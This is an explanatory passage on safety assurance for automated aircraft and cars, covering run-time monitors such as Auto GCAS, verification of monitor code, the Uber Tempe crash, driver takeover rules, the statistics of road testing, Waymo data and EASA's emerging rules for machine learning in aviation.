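Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor can take control from an unverified component. This component, called the primary controller, carries out the mission and may be a pilot, a neural network or a very complicated conventional program. The monitor watches the aircraft's state, and a switching rule replaces the primary controller's commands with those of a simple backup when necessary.

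Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software without risking the system it controlled. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, and this work stays the same however complicated the primary controller becomes.

That makes the design attractive for certification. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks directly. It identifies the ASTM F3269-21 standard and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. The predecessor, for unmanned aircraft, follows the Simplex pattern and allows several backups for different dangers. F3269-21 also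 allows designs that adjust commands gradually instead of switching. ASTM is a standards body, so an aviation authority still has to accept the approach for a particular aircraft.

### Proving that the backup always has time

It is not enough for the monitor to check that the aircraft is above the ground. At 300 feet in the 30-degree dive, the aircraft is still above the ground, but a 5 *g* pull cannot save it. The monitor must check that the aircraft is within a smaller set of states, *S*, from which the backup keeps it clear of the ground and brings it to a state where it can remain safely. For a fixed-wing aircraft, that end state might be circling at a safe height.

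At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in *S*, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it uses the backup. An aircraft that starts in *S* therefore stays there, because every accepted command leads to a state in *S*, and *S* is defined so that the backup never takes the aircraft out of it. This argument doesn't depend on what the primary controller does, so it holds for an expert pilot, an unconscious pilot or an untrained neural network.

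If the monitor checks ten times a second, the diving aircraft loses 40 feet between checks. At 700 feet it still has the 670 feet it needs, but by the next check it would be at 660, so the backup must start now. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the computer also calculates the recovery path only at separate moments. To prove that the aircraft stays clear between those moments, engineers need a bound on how far it can move in that time.

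The 670-foot figure is also based on an exact speed and an exact pull. Reachable sets remove this restriction by following every state the aircraft could be in. If the speed is between 800 and 820 feet per second and the pull is between 4.5 and 5 *g*, the same formula gives a loss of 670 to 800 feet. The monitor has to allow for 800 feet, so the uncertainty makes it intervene about a third of a second earlier.

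Barrier functions describe the edge of the safe set with a formula. In this example, let *b* be the aircraft's height above the ground minus the height a recovery needs. The aircraft is safe while *b* is at least zero, and a controller can keep it there by always satisfying

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *b*,

where *k* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains, so it never falls below zero. A filter then picks the command closest to the pilot's that meets the condition. The engineer must also prove that such a command always exists within the aircraft's limits, which is often the hardest part.

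The filter acts more smoothly than a sudden switch, but it starts earlier. Our diving aircraft loses margin at 400 feet per second. With *k* = 0.5 per second, the filter begins to act when *b* falls to 800 feet, two seconds before the last possible moment. To meet the 1.5-second criterion, *k* would have to be at least 0.67 per second, though pilots may tolerate a gentle early correction better than an early 5 *g* pull.

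### From the proof to the monitor's code

These proofs cover a monitor's design, but the aircraft runs a compiled program. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) set out to close this gap for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the condition to watch for, and Copilot generates a C program that raises an alarm when that condition occurs.

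Their tool, CopilotVerifier, treats the description and the C program as two state machines. It proves that if they start in matching states and receive the same input, they move to matching states and raise the same alarms with the same data at every step. It also proves either that neither can crash or that both crash on exactly the same inputs. The tool produces a separate proof for each monitor Copilot generates, which is much easier than proving the whole compiler correct. Scott and colleagues built it in just under a year, mostly from existing tools.

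It found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and C code that did not match the description. One bug was in a function that returns the sign of a number. The C version returned 1 for zero instead of 0, so a monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed could have treated level flight as a climb. The developers have since fixed these bugs.

If an engineer typed 570 feet instead of 670 in the description, the proof would still succeed and the C program would wait until 570 feet. The work also covers only the monitor's program and leaves the backup manoeuvre and the aircraft's motion to other proofs.

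### Flights with protected controllers

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a protector based on barrier functions on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight experiments. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre to measure how close the aircraft is to the edge of its safe set, then blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The pilot has full control far from the edge, and the backup's share rises as the aircraft gets closer, up to 100% if necessary.

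Guardrails kept the aircraft within set limits on *g*-forces, altitude and position in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights, while the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen tests are few, but they were harder than ordinary flying. Singletary and colleagues also intend the system to supervise AI controllers, but in these flights it supervised a person.

In 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA let machine-learning software fly the same aircraft, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The X-62A has automatic limits that disconnect experimental software. Safety pilots aboard could also disconnect it, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, a pace that would be very hard to match if every change required full verification. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion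 Using Onboard Tactical AI* (February 2026) reported that test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile.

The learned software in the dogfights had two kinds of protection, and the second was a pilot ready to take over. Safe flights with such a pilot are weaker evidence that the software would be safe in an aircraft without one.

### How often the protector has to work

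According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights during development without a failure. If these were independent trials of realistic emergencies, the true failure rate would be below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. That is excellent for a pilot who needs saving once in a million hours. But if a learned controller flew towards the ground once every ten hours, the tests could not rule out a crash every 5,600 hours. The proof shows that the protector works every time, provided the sensors, computers and control surfaces work, and a poor controller relies on that assumption far more often. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

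Wrong data are a particular problem because the monitor and the backup often share them. If the altitude reading is 100 feet too high, the diving aircraft starts its recovery a quarter of a second late. A new radio mast may be missing from the terrain map. A failed navigation unit could even make the computer roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting systems and stays off if one has failed. That is reasonable when an alert pilot is flying, but with an unproven controller, turning off the protector removes the only verified part, so the aircraft would need another safe way to end the flight.

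Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off too. In the psychological research that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, but having the off switch also helped pilots trust the system. In the invented example above, turning it off for a fifth of all flying would raise the overall risk from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The real effect could be worse, because pilots are most likely to find the system annoying in low flying, where they also need it most. Instead of switching it off, they can choose a setting with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

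### When no backup is safe

Some missions include periods without a safe backup. An aircraft refueling from a tanker cannot pull up at 5 *g*, and a landing aircraft has to approach the ground. Auto GCAS stays off in both situations, so neither its protection nor any proof about it covers them.

A less agile aircraft, limited to 2 *g*, would lose about 2,660 feet in the example dive, four times as much as the F-16. A system that could only pull up would have to intervene very early, perhaps while the pilot was planning to turn away from the mountain. Designs for cargo aircraft therefore consider three or more manoeuvres and wait until only one would still avoid a collision.

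Two dangers can also require conflicting responses. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, pulling up may take it over the boundary. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even though this may break the other limit. Its engineers can verify each backup separately, but the proof that the aircraft stays within all its limits no longer holds. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that respects every limit, but it needs more resources and more verification.

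### Handing control back

The simplest rule would return control as soon as the immediate danger had passed. If an unconscious pilot were still slumped against the stick, the aircraft could alternate repeatedly between diving and recovering. Auto GCAS avoids this by waiting until the course is clear before it returns control. Other systems keep the backup in control for a fixed time or until a person has assessed the problem.

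But once the course is clear, Auto GCAS may return control to a pilot who is still incapacitated. The pull-up in the example takes a little over three seconds, while a pilot who loses consciousness from high *g* is typically incapacitated for 20 to 30 seconds. The monitor stays on, so it can recover the aircraft again if the aircraft starts another dive, and the first recovery has at least left the aircraft upright and moving away from the ground.

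A disoriented pilot may be more dangerous than an unconscious one, because the disoriented pilot is still acting on a false sense of which way is up. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was reportedly upside down when Auto GCAS activated and about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. After such a recovery, level flight can still feel wrong, and the pilot may roll the aircraft back into danger.

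Designers could require the pilot to press a button before getting control back, but a disoriented pilot could press it too. Withholding control for longer would give the pilot time to check the instruments, but it would also keep an alert pilot from avoiding another aircraft. Letting the pilot interrupt a recovery creates the same conflict, since it protects an alert pilot from a false activation but also lets a disoriented one cancel a correct recovery. The proof covers repeated handovers only if the pilot never interrupts a recovery at the wrong moment.

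## Automated driving: the driver as fallback and the limits of road evidence

Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot who may be unable to fly. Most automated cars reverse the roles. The software drives, and a person takes over when it reaches its limits. The safety argument then depends on whether that person is watching and, if not, on how soon they can start driving.

### A supervisor in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

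The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

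Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they made the software wait one second before braking in an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car gave the operator no alert. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limit after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

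This design depended on the operator watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the cabin videos. The company had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations,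 its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

Suppose the software fails to respond to a hazard once every 10,000 miles. If these failures happen at random, an operator who looks down 34% of the time will be looking down during one of them about every 29,000 miles. Better software would fail less often, but the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. The operator's miss rate must therefore be remeasured whenever the software improves, as with the readers in breast screening.

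### Ten seconds to take over

The operator in Tempe was supposed to watch the road constantly. *UN Regulation No. 157*, by contrast, covers cars that let the driver attend to something else and request the driver's help when necessary. The original version, adopted in 2020, allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The amendment entered into force in January 2023.

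When the car approaches the edge of its operating domain, or detects that the driver is no longer available, it issues a transition demand, or request to take over. Displays that the driver was using for other activities must switch off at that moment, according to an earlier United Nations text. The car keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has failed severely. In ten seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h.

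Most measured takeover times are shorter than ten seconds, but they vary widely. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual test conditions ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20. Many of these experiments confronted drivers with an urgent hazard, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers asked to take over without urgency in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Regaining steady control of the steering can take longer. Drivers in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do so.

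A safety argument has to consider the slowest drivers. Suppose, using invented figures, that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of four seconds, and that one driver in 20 needs more than ten. Allowing 20 seconds instead of ten would leave only about one driver in 500 too late. But if one driver in 200 has fallen asleep, the extra time would do little to help them, and sleeping drivers would account for most of the late responses.

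A late response by the driver usually leads to a stop in a motorway lane rather than directly to a crash. That is much better than what happened in Tempe, but a stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous. The car should therefore detect a lapse in the driver's attention before it needs the driver to take over.

### A controller that allows for its own mistakes

Regulation 157 suggests signs such as blinking, eye closure and head movements for checking whether the driver is available, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) proposed a system that tracks the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating. A neural network predicts whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how long that would take and how well the driver would then handle the car. In earlier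 tests its accuracy was 96%, 93% and 83% respectively. The system uses these predictions and the car's speed to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then chooses which alerts to use, aiming to keep the driver attentive without causing too much nuisance.

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, included the network's mistakes in the calculation that produces the controller. They first run the network on test data for which they know the driver's true state, and count its errors. If the test data contain 200 cases of inattentive drivers and the network labels 20 of them attentive, then

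P(label "attentive", given an inattentive driver) = 20/200 = 0.1.

A Markov model describes how the driver's true state changes. At each observation, the method multiplies the probability of the true state by the probability of the label the network would give it. The controller can react only to the label, so the results include late alerts caused by the network missing an inattentive driver, and needless alerts to attentive drivers.

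The controller can also use checks on each label to decide how far to rely on it. One check tests whether the network's confidence is at least 80%, after a correction to match its accuracy more closely. Another tests whether the label would stay the same if the input changed slightly. Calinescu and colleagues measure separate error rates for labels that pass and labels that fail. In their other case study, a robot that predicts collisions, the network recognised 95% of harmless situations when its label passed the confidence check and only 50% when it failed. A controller can therefore act on labels that pass and be cautious with those that fail.

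The driver's controller could use any combination of a visual alert, a sound and a vibration. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk had to be at most 100 points and the expected nuisance at most 6,000. There are usually too many possible controllers to check them all. Even the 2021 design, with two alerts and two speeds, had 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, and used PRISM to calculate the risk and nuisance of each candidate.

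After five hours, the search had produced controllers that met both limits in the model. With the confidence check, the best ones came close to the results possible with an error-free network, and adding the second check helped very little. The researchers also designed controllers as if every label were correct. None of these was predicted to meet both limits, and the predictions differed from the controllers' results in the model.

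These results hold on the road only if the network's measured error rates also hold there. All the driver data came from one simulator study, with a quarter of it set aside to measure the network's errors. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the controllers may break their limits if the test data do not represent real conditions. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to calculate a new controller when conditions change. That could keep the error rates current, but an authority would have to approve a controller knowing that it would keep changing afterwards.

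Like the first model of the robot handing over a table leg, this one treats repeated errors as independent. But if a driver's sunglasses hide her eyes, the network may fail to detect her for the whole trip.

Two other inputs need evidence. The first is how quickly drivers lose attention and how well each alert restores it. Calinescu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this is much harder to determine than the controller's own timing. The second is what a risk point means. The limit of 100 applies to an average over many trips, and somebody would have to relate it to actual crashes before it could support a safety claim.

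### How much driving would be enough

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times without killing anyone. Suppose each trip has the same small probability *r* of a fatal crash. The probability of *n* trips without one is then about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* trips without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on *r* is therefore

3/*n*.

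For 50,000 trips, the bound is one fatal crash in about 17,000 trips, so the record was no evidence that the true rate was lower. It also applied only to the software and its operators together, and there were probably two operators in the car for part of the time.

By the same formula, showing that a catastrophe happens at most once in a billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

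In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered two ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but the extrapolation would have to reach rates thousands of times lower than any observed. The other is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give a tiny joint failure rate. Experiments had shown, however, that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

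Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who later worked on breast screening, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take an assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*),

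which is only one half when *s* equals *t*. A thousand good hours thus give even odds of another thousand. An assessor who is confident of a rate of 10⁻⁹ after a test of feasible length must have been nearly as confident before it.

Deaths on the road are much more common than aircraft catastrophes, so cars need less testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car's death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise must be based on nearly a hundred deaths.

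### What earlier evidence can contribute

Besides road testing, engineers may already have good reasons from a car's design, proofs and simulation to expect it to be safe. Conservative Bayesian inference takes these reasons into account while assuming as little as possible about the failure rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

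In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability *θ* that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. The method then distributes the probabilities in the way that makes a test without deaths least reassuring. It puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, and the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, the highest acceptable rate. After *n* miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is at most *p* = *θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)).

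Suppose *p* is the human average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the engineering goal is a hundred times better.

| Belief before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who is 90% confident beforehand needs a quarter of the test miles Kalra and Paddock calculated, while a sceptic needs more than their full figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, also finds that it has a substantial advantage only if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. For the aircraft target, even a 90% belief that the software is ten times better than required leaves about 830 million hours of testing.

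A formal proof can raise *θ*, but only as far as the assessor trusts its assumptions. If there is a 10% chance that drivers respond more slowly than the proof assumes, the proof alone cannot justify a belief above 90%.

A single death in the test reduces confidence to zero unless the assessor can also defend a lower limit on the rate. Without that limit, the least favourable distribution puts all of *θ* at a rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. Zhao and colleagues include a lower limit in their method for this reason.

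The formula also assumes that each mile is independent of the others and that the software does not change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the first assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. The second assumption is rarely true of cars. Because Waymo kept updating its software, Zhao and colleagues also studied how often human drivers took over during 51 months of its road tests.

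### What driverless miles show so far

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. By September 2025 it had reported 127 million miles of this driving. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would only have ruled out death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the American average.

People died in at least two crashes involving a Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him. Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the statistics for human drivers also count vehicles that were not at fault. Two such crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The rate for all American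 vehicles, a little under two, is well inside that range, so we cannot tell from these miles whether Waymo's cars have fatal crashes more or less often than others.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is stronger. Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). This is good evidence of an improvement in those cities with the software used at the time. Deaths will probably fall too, but the injury data cannot establish that, because a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing many minor crashes.

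### Rules for cars without a driver

Regulators therefore combine road tests with other evidence. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on what happens once the cars are in use. Those reports could eventually reveal a wrong assumption about drivers that tests before approval were too short to detect. Regulation 157 still covers lane-keeping systems, as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* confirmed in May 2026.

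A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to, but it can request help from a remote worker, for example when it cannot determine whether a road is closed. At Waymo, the worker answers the question and the car still does the driving. The model of the human must therefore include delays in the radio link, the worker's limited view through the cameras, and a queue of requests, because one worker serves many cars.

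Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour to remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average about eight workers are busy, so a team of 15 can usually answer at once. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, answering them takes 100 workers. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars requested confirmation at the dark junctions, requests built up faster than workers could answer them, and some cars stood still in traffic. Such a backlog would have looked almost impossible in a model that assumes each car's chance of a quick answer is independent of the others'.

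## European aviation rules for AI: what a proof counts for

No feasible test can show that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours, so an aviation authority has to decide what other evidence it will accept. Its detailed rules for conventional software let manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. These rules do not fit software that learns from data, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing new ones. Proofs can meet only some of the proposed requirements, and many of the others concern the pilot.

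### When a proof can replace a test

DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, gives each program a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must cover the code.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
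|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

A program might sound an alarm if another aircraft is close and approaching, or if the pilot presses a test button. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result by itself. With 30 such conditions, a manufacturer might need only 31 tests, although there are about a billion combinations. That is a reasonable compromise for testing, but a proof can cover every combination.

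DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, sets out when a proof may count in place of tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must never report a property as true when it might be false. The manufacturer must justify every assumption. It must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing they don't call for, because it can no longer rely on tests to reveal unneeded code. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory, since a proof about the source code does not cover the hardware.

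In *Formal Methods Case Studies for DO-333* (2014), written for NASA, Darren Cofer and Steven Miller applied the supplement to a flight guidance system with two channels, one for each pilot's side. They used theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value a variable can take, so it can rule out errors such as division by zero. They were illustrating what evidence each method could supply and did not attempt a complete certification. Airbus had already used proofs to replace tests of individual functions in some of the A380's flight software.

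A proof of this kind earns credit for showing that the software meets its requirements. If the MD-88 autopilot had been required to disarm the altitude capture on entering ALT CAP, a proof that it did so would have fully met the objective, but the captain would still have flown through his target altitude.

### Why a neural network does not fit

Under DO-178C, engineers break each requirement down into smaller ones until they can trace every line of code to the requirement it serves. Nobody can do this for "recognise a runway in a camera image", so engineers train a network on examples instead. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace any single one of them to a requirement.

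The coverage rules fail too. In the ACAS Xu networks, the same few lines of code calculate each of the 300 internal units, with one decision that checks whether the unit's input is negative. A single run normally includes both negative and positive unit inputs, so one test can cover every statement and every decision while exploring only one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of positive and negative inputs.

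The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition for machine learning projects, states that the European specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover explainability.

### EASA's levels and the state of its rules

EASA classifies AI by how people and the system divide the work. EASA (2026) described four levels to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post on the latest draft guidance, explains how those levels are subdivided.

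| Level | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1: assistance | Improves what the user perceives (1A) or supports a choice (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Selects and carries out actions, towards the user's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversees the AI and can override it |
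| 3: advanced automation | Has full authority to decide and act | Can step in from a distance when alerted (3A), or has no part (3B) |

These levels resemble the roles of adviser, supervisor and fallback in the earlier cases. How strict the evidence must be depends on both the level and the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system that recommends an emergency manoeuvre may need stronger evidence than a Level 2 system that tidies a display.

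None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA had planned it for 2026, but it had not been published as of September.

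The other document is a concept paper, in which EASA explains what it expects before it has made formal rules. EASA published the draft of the third issue on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. The second issue, from 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It isn't binding either, but EASA says in it that individual certification projects may refer to the material, so a manufacturer can face these expectations well before they become law.

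A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), an industry standard to accompany the rules. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. In 2024 EASA was already planning to rely on it, but it was still a draft in 2025. The first version is intended for models that stop learning before they enter service.

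### Checking the data as well as the code

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learned components, which makes a W. In the first V, engineers specify and collect the data, train the model and check what it has learned. In the second, they turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and check that it behaves the same way.

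EASA calls the whole process learning assurance. The manufacturer first has to define the operating domain, once for the whole system and again, in more detail, for the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the second definition as crucial to the developer's argument, because it also guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data. For example, the domain of a runway detector trained only on clear days would have to exclude fog, even if the detector performed very well on clear days.

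Manufacturers have to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model generalises to cases outside its training data, and that it is robust, meaning that small disturbances do not change its output much. EASA sponsored the MLEAP research project to find practical ways to show all three.

Proof is most useful for showing robustness. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace explored this in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023), with a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. An engineer can use a prover to check whether small measurement errors could greatly change the estimate, or whether the network could predict a longer life for a more damaged bearing. A proof covers every input in the stated range, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, because a network that always predicts 500 hours would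 pass both checks.

Proofs can't replace the data requirements, because whether a data set represents future flights depends on what those flights are like. Proofs also need tools, and EASA says a tool might not need its own approval if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This helps formal methods, because an unreliable learned program could safely search for proofs, provided a simple, trusted checker verifies every proof it finds.

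### A diversion assistant from first description to service

The finalists in an EASA competition this September included FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and notice uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker. A simpler assistant could rank airports when a flight has to land early. A neural network would predict the landing distance from the weather, runway surface and aircraft weight. A conventional program would then remove runways that are too short and rank the rest, and the pilot would choose.

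| Step | What the manufacturer has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The assistant advises and the pilot decides, which makes it Level 1B | Expert judgement |
| Safety assessment | The effect of recommending an unsuitable runway | Expert judgement, with simulator trials |
| Data | Recorded landings cover the operating domain | Statistical tests and expert judgement |
| Learned model | Predictions are accurate on landings it has not seen | Test |
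| Robustness | More tailwind never shortens the predicted distance | Proof |
| Conventional program | Runways that are too short never appear in the list | Proof, under DO-333 |
| Installation | The network gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer | Test |
| Explanation and oversight | Pilots notice and reject bad recommendations | Simulator trial |
| Service | Conditions and pilots' behaviour stay as assumed | Monitoring |

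The safety assessment comes early and depends on what the crew is assumed to do. If they always check the landing distance themselves, a bad recommendation only adds to their work, but otherwise the aircraft could run off the end of a runway. Boeing's engineers made the same kind of assumption when they gave an MCAS failure a lower severity rating. The assumption could also decide whether the proposal covers the assistant at all, because *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, 120magl's unofficial summary for drone pilots, lists systems with the potential for catastrophic failure among the proposal's exclusions.

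The data also have gaps that the total number of landings doesn't show. With five weather and aircraft variables divided into five ranges each, there are 3,125 combinations, so 100,000 recorded landings average 32 per combination. But if only 1% of the landings were on icy runways, the 625 combinations with ice share 1,000 landings, and some of them probably have none. The manufacturer can collect more data, simulate the missing landings or exclude ice from the operating domain. If it excludes ice, the assistant must recognise when a runway is icy.

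The 3/*n* rule from road testing also applies to the model's accuracy. If the network makes no dangerous underestimate in 30,000 test landings, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is one in 10,000. The bound holds only if the test landings resemble those for which crews will use the assistant. Diversions often happen in bad weather, so a random sample of ordinary landings would overstate the network's accuracy.

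The proof about the conventional program is strong but easy to overrate. It might establish that every runway in the list is at least 15% longer than the predicted landing distance, but it does not show that the prediction is correct. If the prediction is 1,900 metres, a runway of 2,200 metres qualifies, yet an aircraft that really needs 2,300 metres will run off the end.

A small design change would make the proof much more useful. The program could also look up the landing distance in the aircraft's approved tables and use the longer of the two figures. Engineers could then prove that the assistant never accepts a runway that the tables rule out, whatever the network predicts, much as the safety net for ACAS Xu keeps its networks' outputs consistent with the original table. An overly cautious prediction could still remove the only good runway within reach, so the accuracy tests remain necessary.

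### What EASA requires on human factors

The remaining evidence concerns whether the pilot can oversee the assistant. EASA told the authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors. One question it suggests for applicants is "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

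According to 120magl, the proposal's article on human-centred design covers explanations during operation, situational awareness shared between the person and the AI, changes in who does which task, and error management. These explanations are for the pilot, who needs to know at the right moment why an airport tops the list. Engineers and accident investigators need a far more technical account, which EASA treats separately.

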